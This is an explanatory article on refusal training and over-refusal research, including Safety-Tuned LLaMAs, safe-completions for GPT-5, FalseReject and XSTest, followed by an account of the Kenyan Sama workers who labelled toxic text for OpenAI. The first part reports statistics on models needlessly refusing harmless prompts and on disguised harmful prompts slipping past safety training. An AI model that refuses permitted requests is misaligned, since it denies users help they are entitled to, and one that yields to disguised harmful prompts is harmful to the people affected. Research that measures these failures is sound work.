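Refusal training introduces toxic text into instruction tuning by mixing abusive or dangerous prompts, each paired with a good response, into the ordinary supervised data. With the usual loss mask, the model receives the harmful prompt as input, but the loss is computed only on the response.

In an early open experiment, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) showed how few pairs of instructions and safe responses are needed to teach a model to respond safely. They started with questions that workers had written for Anthropic to provoke harmful answers. They used GPT-3.5 to turn 2,000 of these questions into instructions and to write safe responses, mostly refusals. For example, "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus between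 100 and 2,000 of these pairs.

Without safety pairs, the model responded unsafely to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 pairs made its responses much less harmful without lowering its scores on general benchmarks. Models trained only on harmful questions obeyed harmful instructions more often than models trained on harmful instructions. With 2,000 pairs, the model was needlessly cautious in responding to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

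The wording of the refusals seems to cause part of this problem. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, took 256 of the pairs and rewrote the responses in several ways, using only a stock refusal ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request"), only the reason for refusing, or both. They added 1,024 ordinary examples and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each version.

| Training responses to harmful prompts | Harmful prompts answered (AdvBench) | Harmful prompts answered (MaliciousInstruct) | Harmless prompts answered (XSTest) | Harmless prompts answered (OKTest) |
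|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Stock refusal only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Reason only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |

Moving the stock refusal from the beginning of the response to the end led the model to answer 60 per cent of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 39 per cent. Reasons that named the requested act, such as counterfeiting money, also worked better than reasons that referred only to "this kind of behavior". Kim and Kim conclude that a stock opening teaches the model to react to alarming words, while a specific explanation teaches it what is wrong with the request. For example, a model trained on stock openings refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Training on reasons alone made the model slightly less safe, as it answered 6 per cent of the MaliciousInstruct prompts instead of 2 per cent.

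### Partial answers

Some requests deserve neither a full answer nor a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5 to handle them. Its earlier model, o3, had learned to answer or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. It gave full specifications when asked in neutral technical language how to set off a firework compound from a distance, but refused when a blunter prompt asked for the same information.

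In the new supervised stage, OpenAI gives a model the prompt together with the safety policy for the prompt's category. The model responds with a full answer, a general answer without usable detail, or a refusal with an explanation and suggested alternatives. A second model discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains a new model on the remaining prompts and responses, including the reasoning, so that it learns to apply the policy without having it in the prompt.

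The reinforcement learning stage multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety.

A detailed answer to a dangerous question might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.1, while a safe general answer might score 0.6 and 1, giving 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as far as the policy allows.

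OpenAI compared the new model with one trained to refuse, which differed only in this part of its training. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90 per cent of the new model's responses safe, against 87 per cent of the other model's. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent. The new model also got higher helpfulness scores from OpenAI's automatic grader, but the grader's scale gave flat refusals the lowest possible mark, so the human ratings are better evidence. The new model got slightly worse automatic safety grades on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, although its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful.

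*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides an open dataset that teaches something similar, with about 15,000 training pairs and 1,100 test prompts in 44 categories. One language model wrote prompts that looked harmful but weren't, and another tried to tell whether they were unsafe. Prompts were kept only if at least one of a group of models refused them. The responses distinguish the safe reading of the question from the unsafe one, answer the safe one, and warn about the other.

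The table shows the share of acceptable responses from Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning on 1,300 of these pairs mixed with 12,000 ordinary ones.

| Training data | Harmful prompts (AdvBench) | Harmful prompts (Sorry-Bench) | Harmless prompts (OR-Bench, hard) | Harmless prompts (FalseReject) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 100% | 94.7% | 44.6% | 57.4% |
| Tülu 3 and FalseReject | 100% | 95.6% | 64.7% | 98.8% |
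| OpenThoughts (long reasoning) | 17.1% | 32.9% | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| OpenThoughts and FalseReject | 100% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |

The pairs reduced refusals in the model trained on Tülu 3 and made the reasoning model much safer. The near-perfect scores are partly due to the scoring method, which counts a cautious partial answer as acceptable for both harmful and harmless prompts. A model that gave such an answer to every prompt would score 100 per cent throughout. The FalseReject test prompts also came from the same process as the training prompts, so the rise from 44.6 to 64.7 per cent on OR-Bench is the more convincing result.

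### Measuring needless refusals

The best-known test for needless refusals, *XSTest* (2023), has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, for example because they use a word with two meanings or ask how to "kill" a weed. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, so that a model can't do well by answering everything. The paper attributes these refusals to models being overly sensitive to particular words.

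Newer models do better on XSTest, so researchers have built tests meant to be harder. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts and PHTest has 3,260, all written by language models. Zhang and colleagues ran the same models on several tests, and the models refused 12.1 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts, 6.2 per cent of OR-Bench's and 40.5 per cent of FalseReject's. OR-Bench therefore drew a lower rate of refusals than XSTest despite being larger. FalseReject's rate is high partly because every prompt in it had already drawn a refusal from at least one model, so it is a poor measure of how often ordinary users meet a needless refusal.

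Size and general ability didn't predict how many of the FalseReject prompts each of the 29 tested models answered. GPT-4.5 answered fewer than half. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters answered 78 per cent, while Llama 3.1 with 405 billion answered 56 per cent.

A developer has to measure both kinds of error together. In a comparison by Ettinger and colleagues, one model responded safely to 99.6 per cent of harmful prompts disguised to get past its training, but properly handled only 5.7 per cent of harmless prompts in the same style. Another properly handled all the harmless prompts but responded safely to only 12.6 per cent of the harmful ones.

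Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data reduces needless refusals but makes the model somewhat less safe. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on disguised harmful prompts refused 74 to 84 per cent of harmless prompts written in the same style. With one harmless prompt added for every harmful one, it refused 30 to 51 per cent, but the share of disguised harmful prompts that succeeded rose from 2–3 to 5–8 per cent.

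Later fine-tuning for an ordinary task can also weaken a model's refusals. Toxicity filters often miss the examples responsible because, as *Follow the Gradient* (2026) explains, nothing in them looks harmful.

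## The Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI

In late 2021, OpenAI hired Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company, to have workers in Kenya read and label toxic text. Sama labelled data for large technology firms and advertised itself as an ethical employer. The arrangement became public in January 2023 through a TIME magazine investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023). The investigation drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents from the two companies, including payslips, and on interviews with four of the workers, who spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods.

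### The contracts

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama divided about three dozen workers into three teams, one for each subject. Most were agents, the lowest rank of labeller, and more senior quality analysts checked their work.

From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, ranging from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Some described child sexual abuse, murder, torture, suicide or incest in graphic detail. One worker told Perrigo he had recurring visions after reading a description of a man having sex with a dog in front of a child. All four workers said the work had left them mentally scarred.

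The labelling also took judgement. In March 2022, one worker read a piece of online erotica that began with a rape but later became ambiguous about consent, and she asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. The document containing her question recorded no answer, and OpenAI declined to comment on it. A labeller has to read the whole of such a passage closely, because its opening and ending suggest different labels.

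Sama disputed much of what the workers told Perrigo about their conditions.

| | Perrigo's account | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| OpenAI's payment to Sama of $12.50 an hour | Six to nine times what workers took home | Covered all the project's costs, not only wages |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, according to all four workers | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

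### Pay

According to three of the workers, agents earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month, then about $170. They also got a monthly bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. Over 20 nine-hour shifts, this $240 comes to $1.33 an hour, close to Perrigo's minimum of $1.32 after tax. Commission for speed and accuracy could raise an agent's pay to $1.44 an hour. Quality analysts could make up to $2 an hour if they met all their targets.

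The two accounts of agents' pay are close. The bottom of Sama's range is two cents above the most that Perrigo says an agent could earn, and 14 cents above the least. The tops of the ranges are much further apart, but Sama declined to say which jobs paid close to $3.74. They may have been team leaders' jobs, which Sama included among the project's costs. If most of the labellers were agents, few labellers can have earned that much.

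Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time. Agents earned less than that by Perrigo's account, and the bottom of Sama's pay range was also below it.

The gap between these wages and the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid was not all profit. Sama said that the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. Its wage bill also included the tax deducted from workers' pay. An agent who took home $1.32 an hour received about 11 per cent of OpenAI's rate, and one who took home $3.74 would have received 30 per cent. Sama's profit cannot be calculated from these percentages because the company gave no breakdown of its other costs.

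### Workload

Three workers told Perrigo that Sama expected them to read and label between 150 and 250 passages in a shift. Sama put the figure at 70, which would have given them two to three and a half times as long per passage. The table shows the time each figure allows per passage if a worker took no breaks. The last column gives the longest passage a worker could read in that time at 240 words a minute, a typical silent reading speed for an adult, with no time left to choose a label.

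| Passages per nine-hour shift | Minutes per passage | Longest passage readable in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (Sama) | 7.7 | about 1,850 words |
| 150 (workers, low figure) | 3.6 | about 860 words |
| 250 (workers, high figure) | 2.2 | about 520 words |

A worker who labelled 250 passages a shift could not have read many of the longer ones in full, but the figure is possible if most passages were short or if workers skimmed. A worker who labelled 70 could read a 1,000-word passage in a little over four minutes and still have more than three minutes to choose a label.

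The value of the contracts gives a rough check on how many passages workers labelled per shift. The partnership ended early, and OpenAI put the total value of the contracts at about $150,000. At $12.50 an hour, that would pay for 12,000 hours, or about 1,330 nine-hour shifts. Workers would have labelled about 93,000 passages at 70 per shift, 200,000 at 150, and 333,000 at 250. OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages, which fits Sama's figure of 70 per shift best.

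It doesn't settle the matter, because the workers would have handled far more passages than OpenAI sent if several people labelled each one or if passages went back for correction. The three workers were also describing what Sama expected of them, which may have been more than most people managed. Perrigo had payslips as evidence for the wages, but for the workload there are only the conflicting accounts of the three employees and their employer.

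OpenAI said that it had not set any productivity targets. If so, any pressure to work quickly came from Sama, which paid commission partly for speed. An agent who wanted the full $1.44 therefore had a reason to hurry.

### Counselling

The workers were entitled to see "wellness" counsellors, but all four said sessions were rare because of pressure to be productive. Two said they could attend only group sessions, and one said Sama's managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama denied that workers had access only to group sessions.

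The accounts conflict directly on individual sessions, but otherwise both could be partly true. A company can employ qualified therapists whom its workers seldom see because counselling takes time away from labelling. Perrigo reports no attendance records, which would show how often workers saw a counsellor.

OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health care. It said its "previous understanding" was that Sama offered individual counselling, limited workers' exposure to explicit material and let them refuse any task without penalty, and that only specially trained workers handled sensitive material. This statement doesn't establish that OpenAI had checked whether these safeguards existed.

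A Facebook moderator's experience at Sama suggests that promised support could fail in practice. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes an Ethiopian man who recognised friends among the people being killed in a video he was reviewing. He asked his supervisor for a five-minute break, and she refused. He worked on a different project, on images rather than text, so his account can't confirm what the OpenAI teams said. But it describes the same employer's Nairobi operation in January 2022, when the OpenAI teams were also at work.

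### What OpenAI used the labels for

OpenAI confirmed that the Kenyan workers' labels contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it eventually built into ChatGPT, and to its efforts to remove toxic data from the training sets of tools like ChatGPT. Many developers use both methods, output blocking and data filtering. OpenAI did not say how accurate the detector was or how much of the detector's training data came from Sama. It also doesn't name its outsourcing companies, so Sama may not have been the only one on the project.

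Some accounts describe the work more loosely. A TIME profile of one of the workers says that they classified toxic material "to train ChatGPT to avoid parroting it", which could suggest that ChatGPT itself learned from the labelled passages. BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023) says that the labels were for building ChatGPT's content filter, which is closer to what OpenAI confirmed. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, likewise lists the case as labelling for ChatGPT's "safety systems".

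None of this is evidence that OpenAI used the Kenyan labels as demonstrations, since a label such as "sexual violence" gives a model no response to imitate. OpenAI did not mention using the detector to find prompts for refusal training.

The workers' labels may have helped to train the detector that Markov and colleagues described in 2022, and some may be in the test set that OpenAI published alongside it, but these links are no more than plausible. Perrigo names neither the detector that the labels helped to train nor any published dataset that contains them. The dates fit, and sexual content, hate and violence are three of the 2022 detector's five main categories, but those subjects are so common in moderation that the overlap proves little.

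### The image pilot

In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. The project appears to have been unrelated to ChatGPT, which was released nine months later and at first handled only text. OpenAI did not tell Perrigo exactly what the images were for, but said that it needed to classify harmful images to make its tools safer. It also mentioned filters for pretraining data, so the images were most likely meant for building a filter for the training data of its image-generating models.

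Sama delivered a sample of 1,400 images to OpenAI for $787.50, or about 56 cents each. According to a billing document, some were labelled C4, OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Others showed rape, bestiality, or graphic death and injury. Some of the images were illegal under US law.

The companies disagree about how this happened. Sama said the agreement had not mentioned illegal content, and that OpenAI sent further instructions naming some illegal categories only after work had begun. OpenAI said it never intended Sama to collect C4 images. It blamed a miscommunication, which it said it corrected as soon as Sama told it about the images. It also said it did not open the images, so it could not confirm whether any showed child abuse. The wording of the additional instructions could probably settle the dispute, but neither company's statement quotes it.

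### Why Sama cancelled the work

Within weeks of starting the pilot, Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, including the text labelling. It delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months before the contracts were due to end.

Sama said publicly that it ended its work for OpenAI because of the image pilot. By its account, its East African team raised concerns with executives, who immediately ended the pilot and gave notice on the remaining projects. Sama also said that its staff had accepted OpenAI's request without proper vetting, and that it dismissed people over this.

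In late February, Sama's human resources staff gave the workers a different reason, saying that the company no longer wanted to expose employees to such dangerous content. Four employees also said that managers attributed the decision to an earlier TIME investigation. That article, published on 14 February 2022, described Sama's Facebook moderators watching videos of killings and abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour.

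The timing supports the managers' explanation. On 17 February, three days after the article appeared, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues that the company would wind down its OpenAI work. Perrigo also saw internal messages in which executives tried to contain the damage to Sama's reputation. One client, a Lufthansa subsidiary, had Sama remove evidence of their relationship from its website and later stopped doing business with it.

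But the image pilot began in the same month, and Perrigo gives no date for the instructions about illegal content. If those instructions arrived before 17 February, they could have prompted Gonzalez's message, or made an already embarrassing client seem too risky to keep.

Concern for the workers is less convincing as Sama's only reason for ending the OpenAI work, since it kept moderating Facebook posts for another year. That work exposed people to images and videos at least as disturbing as the text. The Facebook contract was worth $3.9 million, about 20 times as much as the three OpenAI contracts combined, so Sama had far more to lose by giving it up.

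### What the workers lost

The cancellation spared the workers from reading more of this material, but it also cost them money. Sama moved most of them to other projects, where they no longer received the monthly bonus for explicit content. The monthly pay of an agent who earned no commission would have fallen from about $240 to $170, a cut of 29 per cent. Other workers lost their jobs.

The workers objected when managers told them that the decision was meant to protect them. One told Perrigo that they had described the job as "a way to provide for our families". The same people said the work harmed them, but they could still need the money, particularly when nobody was offering them a safer job at the same pay.

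### The workers go public

Richard Mathenge was one of the first workers on the OpenAI project to speak publicly under his own name. He told TIME that he and dozens of colleagues had spent months reading and classifying hate speech, violence and descriptions of sexual abuse. "We were dealing with serious trauma," he said. His account agrees with those of the four anonymous workers, though he could have been one of them.

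In May 2023, Mathenge was among 150 workers who voted to establish an African Content Moderators Union. Hellerstein reports that its supporters had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT. That breadth mattered because these companies often hired through the same outsourcing firms, so members of a union at a single firm would lose their jobs whenever a client moved the work elsewhere. Labelling passages to train a detector also involves much the same reading as deciding whether a Facebook post stays up.

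In July, Mathenge and three former colleagues from the OpenAI project petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate how large technology companies outsource work to Kenya and to pass laws that would help the workers. Mathenge said that the people behind AI "are being treated as trash". The petition targeted the whole outsourcing arrangement, under which OpenAI could pay for the work and specify what it needed while leaving wages and care to Sama.

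### Sama after OpenAI

By then, Sama had given up content moderation. Criddle and Murgia (2023) reported in *Kenya*, for the Financial Times, that Sama was cutting around 200 staff and that several employees would be left without work permits. Sama told Perrigo that it was also abandoning language work to concentrate on computer vision, which includes labelling images and video for AI systems.

Sama's computer vision work also exposed its workers to disturbing material. By early 2026, workers in Kenya were reviewing recordings from Meta's AI smart glasses. According to the AI Incident Database, they reported seeing bank cards, nudity, sex and people using the bathroom. Some of the people in the recordings seemed not to know they had been filmed. Lawsuits and regulatory inquiries followed, and Meta paused the work and then ended its contract with Sama. According to AI Directory, Meta said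 it ended the contract because Sama did not meet its standards.

On 16 April 2026, after its contract with Meta ended, Sama gave notice that it would make 1,108 people redundant in Nairobi. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that the Meta programme had supported a significant portion of Sama's Nairobi operations and that Sama had tried to keep it. Most of the people affected had worked on that programme, as TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* also reports. These were not the OpenAI teams, whose project had ended four years earlier and had involved roughly one person for every 30 redundancies.

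Sama defended its record as an employer in a statement carried by Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees*. It said that its teams received living wages, full medical benefits and on-site counselling from licensed practitioners, and had "consistently" had access to such support. Sama had said something similar about the OpenAI project in 2023, and in both cases it is unclear how often workers could use the counselling.

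Seven months later, on 9 November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was winding down its operations and liquidating its assets, according to a letter to its creditors. The letter cited lawsuits, of which the best known are those by former Facebook moderators. Losing the Meta contract presumably contributed as well, since much of the Nairobi business had depended on it.

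Sama's liquidation makes it harder for former workers to get money from the company, because it will pay its creditors from whatever assets remain, and workers with unproven claims may get little or nothing. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026), published eight days after Perrigo's report, describes a campaign by The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation that works on technology in Africa. The campaign seeks compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies involved and stricter regulation of outsourcing. It is directed mainly at Meta, but its complaint that workers are left to pursue a contractor while the client benefits applies equally to the people who labelled text for OpenAI, because OpenAI had made Sama responsible for their pay and mental health care.

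## Whether the labelling work was exploitative

Whether OpenAI and Sama exploited the Kenyan labellers depends on both what happened and what counts as exploitation. *Exploitation* (Wertheimer and Zwolinski, 2001), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines exploiting others as taking unfair advantage of them. The current version keeps this definition and explains that exploitation can be consensual and can benefit both sides. For example, a hiker dying of thirst in a desert may gladly pay $1,000 for water, and the sale may save the hiker's life. The seller still takes unfair advantage of the hiker, who would have been better off paying a fair price.

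The labellers could therefore have been exploited even if they agreed to the job and gained from it. Critics say that the pay was unfairly low, that the work harmed the labellers psychologically and they were not given adequate care, that their consent was not properly informed or free, and that almost all the gains went to others.

### Low pay

The $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama also had to cover Sama's other costs, so local wages are a better benchmark for the agents' pay. TIME reported that agents took home 5 to 13 per cent less than the minimum wage of $1.52 an hour for a receptionist in Nairobi. The real gap may be smaller, because TIME gave the agents' pay after tax and minimum wages are normally set before tax.

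Sama has said that it paid its teams a living wage, which is one that covers a worker's basic needs. TIME compared the pay only with the legal minimum, a less demanding benchmark that may not be enough to live on.

Many of Sama's workers probably had few alternatives. BigDATAwire cites a 2018 BBC report that about 75 per cent of Sama's workers in Kenya lived in Kibera, a Nairobi slum, and gives the unemployment rate there as 50 per cent. Those figures are only a rough guide to the OpenAI teams, who started three years later and were a small part of the workforce.

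For most of the labellers, the alternative turned out to be another Sama project without the $70 monthly bonus for explicit content. Over 20 nine-hour shifts, that bonus comes to 39 cents an hour, which is roughly how much extra Sama paid people to read about rape and murder instead of labelling something harmless.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a wage unfair. The table applies four standards from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy to the labellers.

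| Standard | A wage is unfair if | The labellers' case |
|---|---|---|
| Division of the gains | The employer keeps far more of the gains from the work than the worker does | Depends on Sama's costs and the labels' value to OpenAI |
| Basic needs | It does not cover what the worker needs to live | Doubtful, since agents earned about the legal minimum |
| Fair market | It is below what a competitive market would pay, without ignorance or undue pressure | Depends on whether high unemployment counts as undue pressure |
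| Past injustice | It is low because of an earlier injustice | Depends on why Nairobi has so few better jobs |

The first standard gives an odd result in the desert case. If the hiker values survival at $1 million, the hiker gets 99.9 per cent of the gains from the sale, which would make the seller the victim. The basic-needs standard, which Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder defend, is hard to apply to small purchases, since nobody expects the price of an apple to support its seller. It works better for a full-time wage. Wertheimer proposed the fair-market standard, and Hillel Steiner defends a version of the past-injustice standard.

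Sama's defenders can reply that it paid the local rate. John Locke thought a merchant could fairly charge more for corn in a town close to famine, because the market price there was higher. He thought it unjust to charge a ship's captain in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sold for 100. Sama seems to have paid all its agents the same basic salary, so there is no sign that it offered less to the most desperate. The defence works only if the local rate is itself fair. It also does little to justify the bonus, since 39 cents an hour is poor compensation if the material caused lasting harm.

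### Psychological harm

All four labellers who spoke to TIME said the work had left them mentally scarred, but four people out of about three dozen can't show how common this was. Studies of content moderators, who check material on online platforms, have larger samples.

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators, mainly in Asia and Latin America, and interviewed a smaller group in the United States. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed moderators at one entertainment company. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, followed people in a support programme at the outsourcing company TaskUs. Stockwell (2024), in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners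 say*, reported on medical assessments for a lawsuit against Meta and Sama.

| People studied | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 166 moderators outside the United States | One questionnaire | 25.9% above the cut-off for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), 48.5% above that for depression |
| 19 American moderators and 26 data labellers or technical support workers | Clinical interviews, repeated after three months | PTSD at the first interview: one moderator, no one in the other group |
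| 160 of about 200 moderators at one company | One questionnaire | 24.4% in moderate to severe distress |
| 311 moderators in a support programme | Repeated questionnaires, up to 16 months into the job | No significant rise in secondary traumatic stress (symptoms caused by other people's trauma) |
| 144 former Facebook moderators in Kenya | Assessments by a hospital's head of mental health | 81% with severe PTSD |

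The questionnaires suggest that distress is common, but they probably overestimate PTSD. Five of the 19 American moderators scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, but interviewers diagnosed it in only one. The interviewers also found a current mood disorder in three moderators and in none of the comparison group, but the groups no longer differed three months later. Gauthier and colleagues report that interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as slightly more severe on average than the comparison group's, though still below clinical levels. That comparison is weak because interviewers seem to have rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. Only one of the 26 comparison workers had such a trauma, and the rest were apparently given a score of zero.

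Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Spence and DeMarco tested moderators before they started the job, so their results can't show that the work caused the distress. Spence and DeMarco found that people who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between distress and daily hours of exposure, but most of their moderators spent four hours or less a day on such material. The OpenAI teams worked nine-hour shifts on a project devoted to distressing material, though it lasted only a few months.

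The Kenyan figures are much higher. Of the 185 people in the lawsuit, 144 volunteered for assessment. Even if none of the other 41 had severe PTSD, about 63 per cent of the claimants did. The psychiatrist, Ian Kanyanya, examined the volunteers about a year after they stopped moderating and said in an affidavit, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that many were "still in a precarious emotional state".

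People who join a lawsuit like this are more likely to be ill than their former colleagues, and losing their jobs may have made their illness worse. The assessments are good evidence that many of Sama's Facebook moderators became seriously ill, but they are a poor basis for estimating the share of all moderators who do. Meta declined to comment on the assessments because of the lawsuit. It said its contracts set expectations for counselling, training and fair pay, and that moderators could choose to see graphic content blurred or in black and white.

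### From images to text

None of these studies separates people who only read text from those who also view images or videos. *HateBuffer* (2025), which describes software that softens hate speech for moderators, explains that images often upset people through their immediate sensory impact, while hateful text upsets them through its meaning. Text may therefore be less shocking, but labellers have to understand its meaning to categorise it correctly.

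Text can also leave pictures in the mind, as it did for the OpenAI labeller who had recurring visions of a scene he had read. Among moderators who had experienced trauma, Gauthier and colleagues found worse PTSD symptoms in those who used mental imagery more. The American psychiatric manual recognises that people can develop PTSD without having seen a traumatic event, if their work repeatedly exposes them to distressing details of it, including through electronic media.

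*AURA* (2024), a paper on protecting people who do this kind of work, says that data on them are so limited that researchers have borrowed findings from other professions, such as emergency dispatching, where people mostly hear about disasters without seeing them. Reading such material for a living can plausibly cause the same kinds of illness as viewing it, but neither the 81 per cent figure nor any other rate from these studies can be applied to the OpenAI teams.

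### Whether the care was adequate

The charge of exploitation rests on the moral premise that a company that profits from dangerous work must take reasonable steps to protect the people who do it. A job can be harmful without being exploitative. Nurses and police officers also do distressing work, which can be fair if they know the risks, earn enough and get proper support.

The TaskUs programme is an example of the support a company can provide. TaskUs screened applicants and gave its moderators paid time during shifts for sessions on coping with stress, which 80 to 90 per cent attended. In a study of the programme, the moderators' average score for secondary traumatic stress, on a scale from 10 to 50, was 21.1 in their first three months and 21.2 after 11 to 16 months. Their resilience and satisfaction with the work fell slightly. However, the study had no comparison group, and the researchers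 worked for TaskUs. Only 131 of the 311 moderators supplied data at the last stage, so some of the worst affected may have left.

In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used their company's wellbeing services had less secondary trauma but no less general distress. Better counselling might therefore have helped the OpenAI teams without protecting them completely. If sessions were as rare as the workers said, Sama provided far less counselling than TaskUs did. If therapists were available at any time, as Sama said, and workers had time to see them, the charge of exploitation is much weaker.

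### Informed and free consent

A worker can give informed consent only if the employer explains what the job involves. TaskUs says it discusses the role with applicants and has them acknowledge what it entails. TIME doesn't report what Sama told the OpenAI teams before they started. Even a careful employer could not have told them reliably how likely they were to become ill, because research on such work is so limited.

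By the time Sama cancelled the contracts, the workers had been reading the material for months and knew what it was like. Their objections to the cancellation suggest that they were willing to continue, whatever they had known at the start. They may still have underestimated the long-term effects of reading it.

The argument that the labellers did not consent freely depends more on their poverty than on missing information. A person with no other way to feed a family may accept almost anything. Zwolinski (2007), in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, replies that workers' choices matter morally even when their options are bad, because choosing a job exercises autonomy and shows what the worker prefers. On this view, taking the job away because the choice wasn't free leaves the worker with even less choice.

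This is a good reason to take the labellers' decision seriously. But accepting a job does not mean accepting every way the employer might run it. The labellers could have freely agreed to read disturbing text, but not to do so without counselling. OpenAI said it had understood that they could refuse any task without penalty. If that was true, their consent was freer than critics suggest, but Sama's commission for speed would still have given them a financial reason not to refuse.

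### Who received the gains

When TIME published its investigation in January 2023, OpenAI was reportedly in talks to raise money at a $29 billion valuation. The Sama contracts were worth about $150,000 in the end, or 0.0005 per cent of that valuation. The Columbia Journalism Review cites a Washington Post story in which a data worker named Paul said of the industry's large budgets, "None of that is trickling down to us."

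Most of the gains clearly went to others. Critics who call this unfair need a view about what workers deserve from the value they help to create. Karl Marx held that capitalists exploit workers by keeping part of the value the workers produce. He based this claim on the theory that labour is the source of all value, which most economists have abandoned. Some later economists said instead that an employer exploits workers by paying them less than their work adds to output. Applying that standard here would require knowing how much the labels added to ChatGPT's value. This can't be worked out from the valuation, which also reflected computers, research, other people's data and investors' hopes. OpenAI called classifying harmful material "a necessary step", but that doesn't establish how much value the step added.

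The charge based on OpenAI's later success adds little to the others, because whether the workers' pay and care were fair doesn't depend on how well ChatGPT did. That success does make the company's failure to do more for these workers look worse.

### Better than nothing, but still unfair

The main evidence in defence of the labelling work is that the workers objected to losing it. It paid more than the other Sama projects to which most of them moved. Philosophers call the general form of this defence the nonworseness claim. On this view, dealing with someone can't be worse than leaving them alone if four conditions hold: you have a right to leave them alone, they consent, both sides benefit, and nobody else is harmed. OpenAI had no obligation to send work to Nairobi, so if the contract made the labellers better off, it is hard to see how signing it could be worse than sending no work there.

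The nonworseness claim works as a defence only if the labellers benefited overall. Someone who developed lasting PTSD in return for an extra 39 cents an hour may well have been better off on another project. Whether the claim applies therefore depends on the evidence of psychological harm, so it can't be used to dismiss that evidence.

Even if everyone benefited, the contract could have been unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers who work on exploitation are sceptical of the nonworseness claim, which holds that a voluntary deal that benefits both sides can't be morally worse than no deal. *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* (2022) argues that sweatshop owners must pay a nonexploitative wage if they hire, even though they don't have to hire anyone. Ordinary obligations are often conditional in this way. For example, a person who chooses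 to hire a cleaner has to treat the cleaner fairly.

As an article in the magazine Noema explains, the claim also allows that exploitation can be wrong even when it is voluntary and benefits both sides. If hiring people on bad terms is wrong, the claim implies only that a worse option for them, such as not hiring them, is wrong too. A person who accepts the claim could conclude that rich companies owe poor workers more than to leave them alone.

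*Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (Faraci, 2019) defends the view that a job can wrongfully exploit a willing worker who benefits from it, but that outsiders should still leave the arrangement alone. This fits the labellers' case well, because Sama could have been treating them unfairly and cancelling the work could still have left them worse off. Zwolinski goes further and doubts that sweatshop workers have a moral right to the improvements critics demand. The labellers' objections don't support that conclusion, because workers can want to keep a job and still think its terms are unfair.

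### What OpenAI and Sama were responsible for

OpenAI chose the text and agreed the hourly rate, but Sama set wages and organised the shifts and counselling, so Sama is more directly responsible for the agents' pay and support. It had also set itself a high standard by marketing itself, according to TIME, as an "ethical AI" company and claiming to have helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty.

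Sama disputes that conditions were bad. OpenAI mostly says that Sama was responsible for pay and care, and that OpenAI had understood that the proper safeguards were in place.

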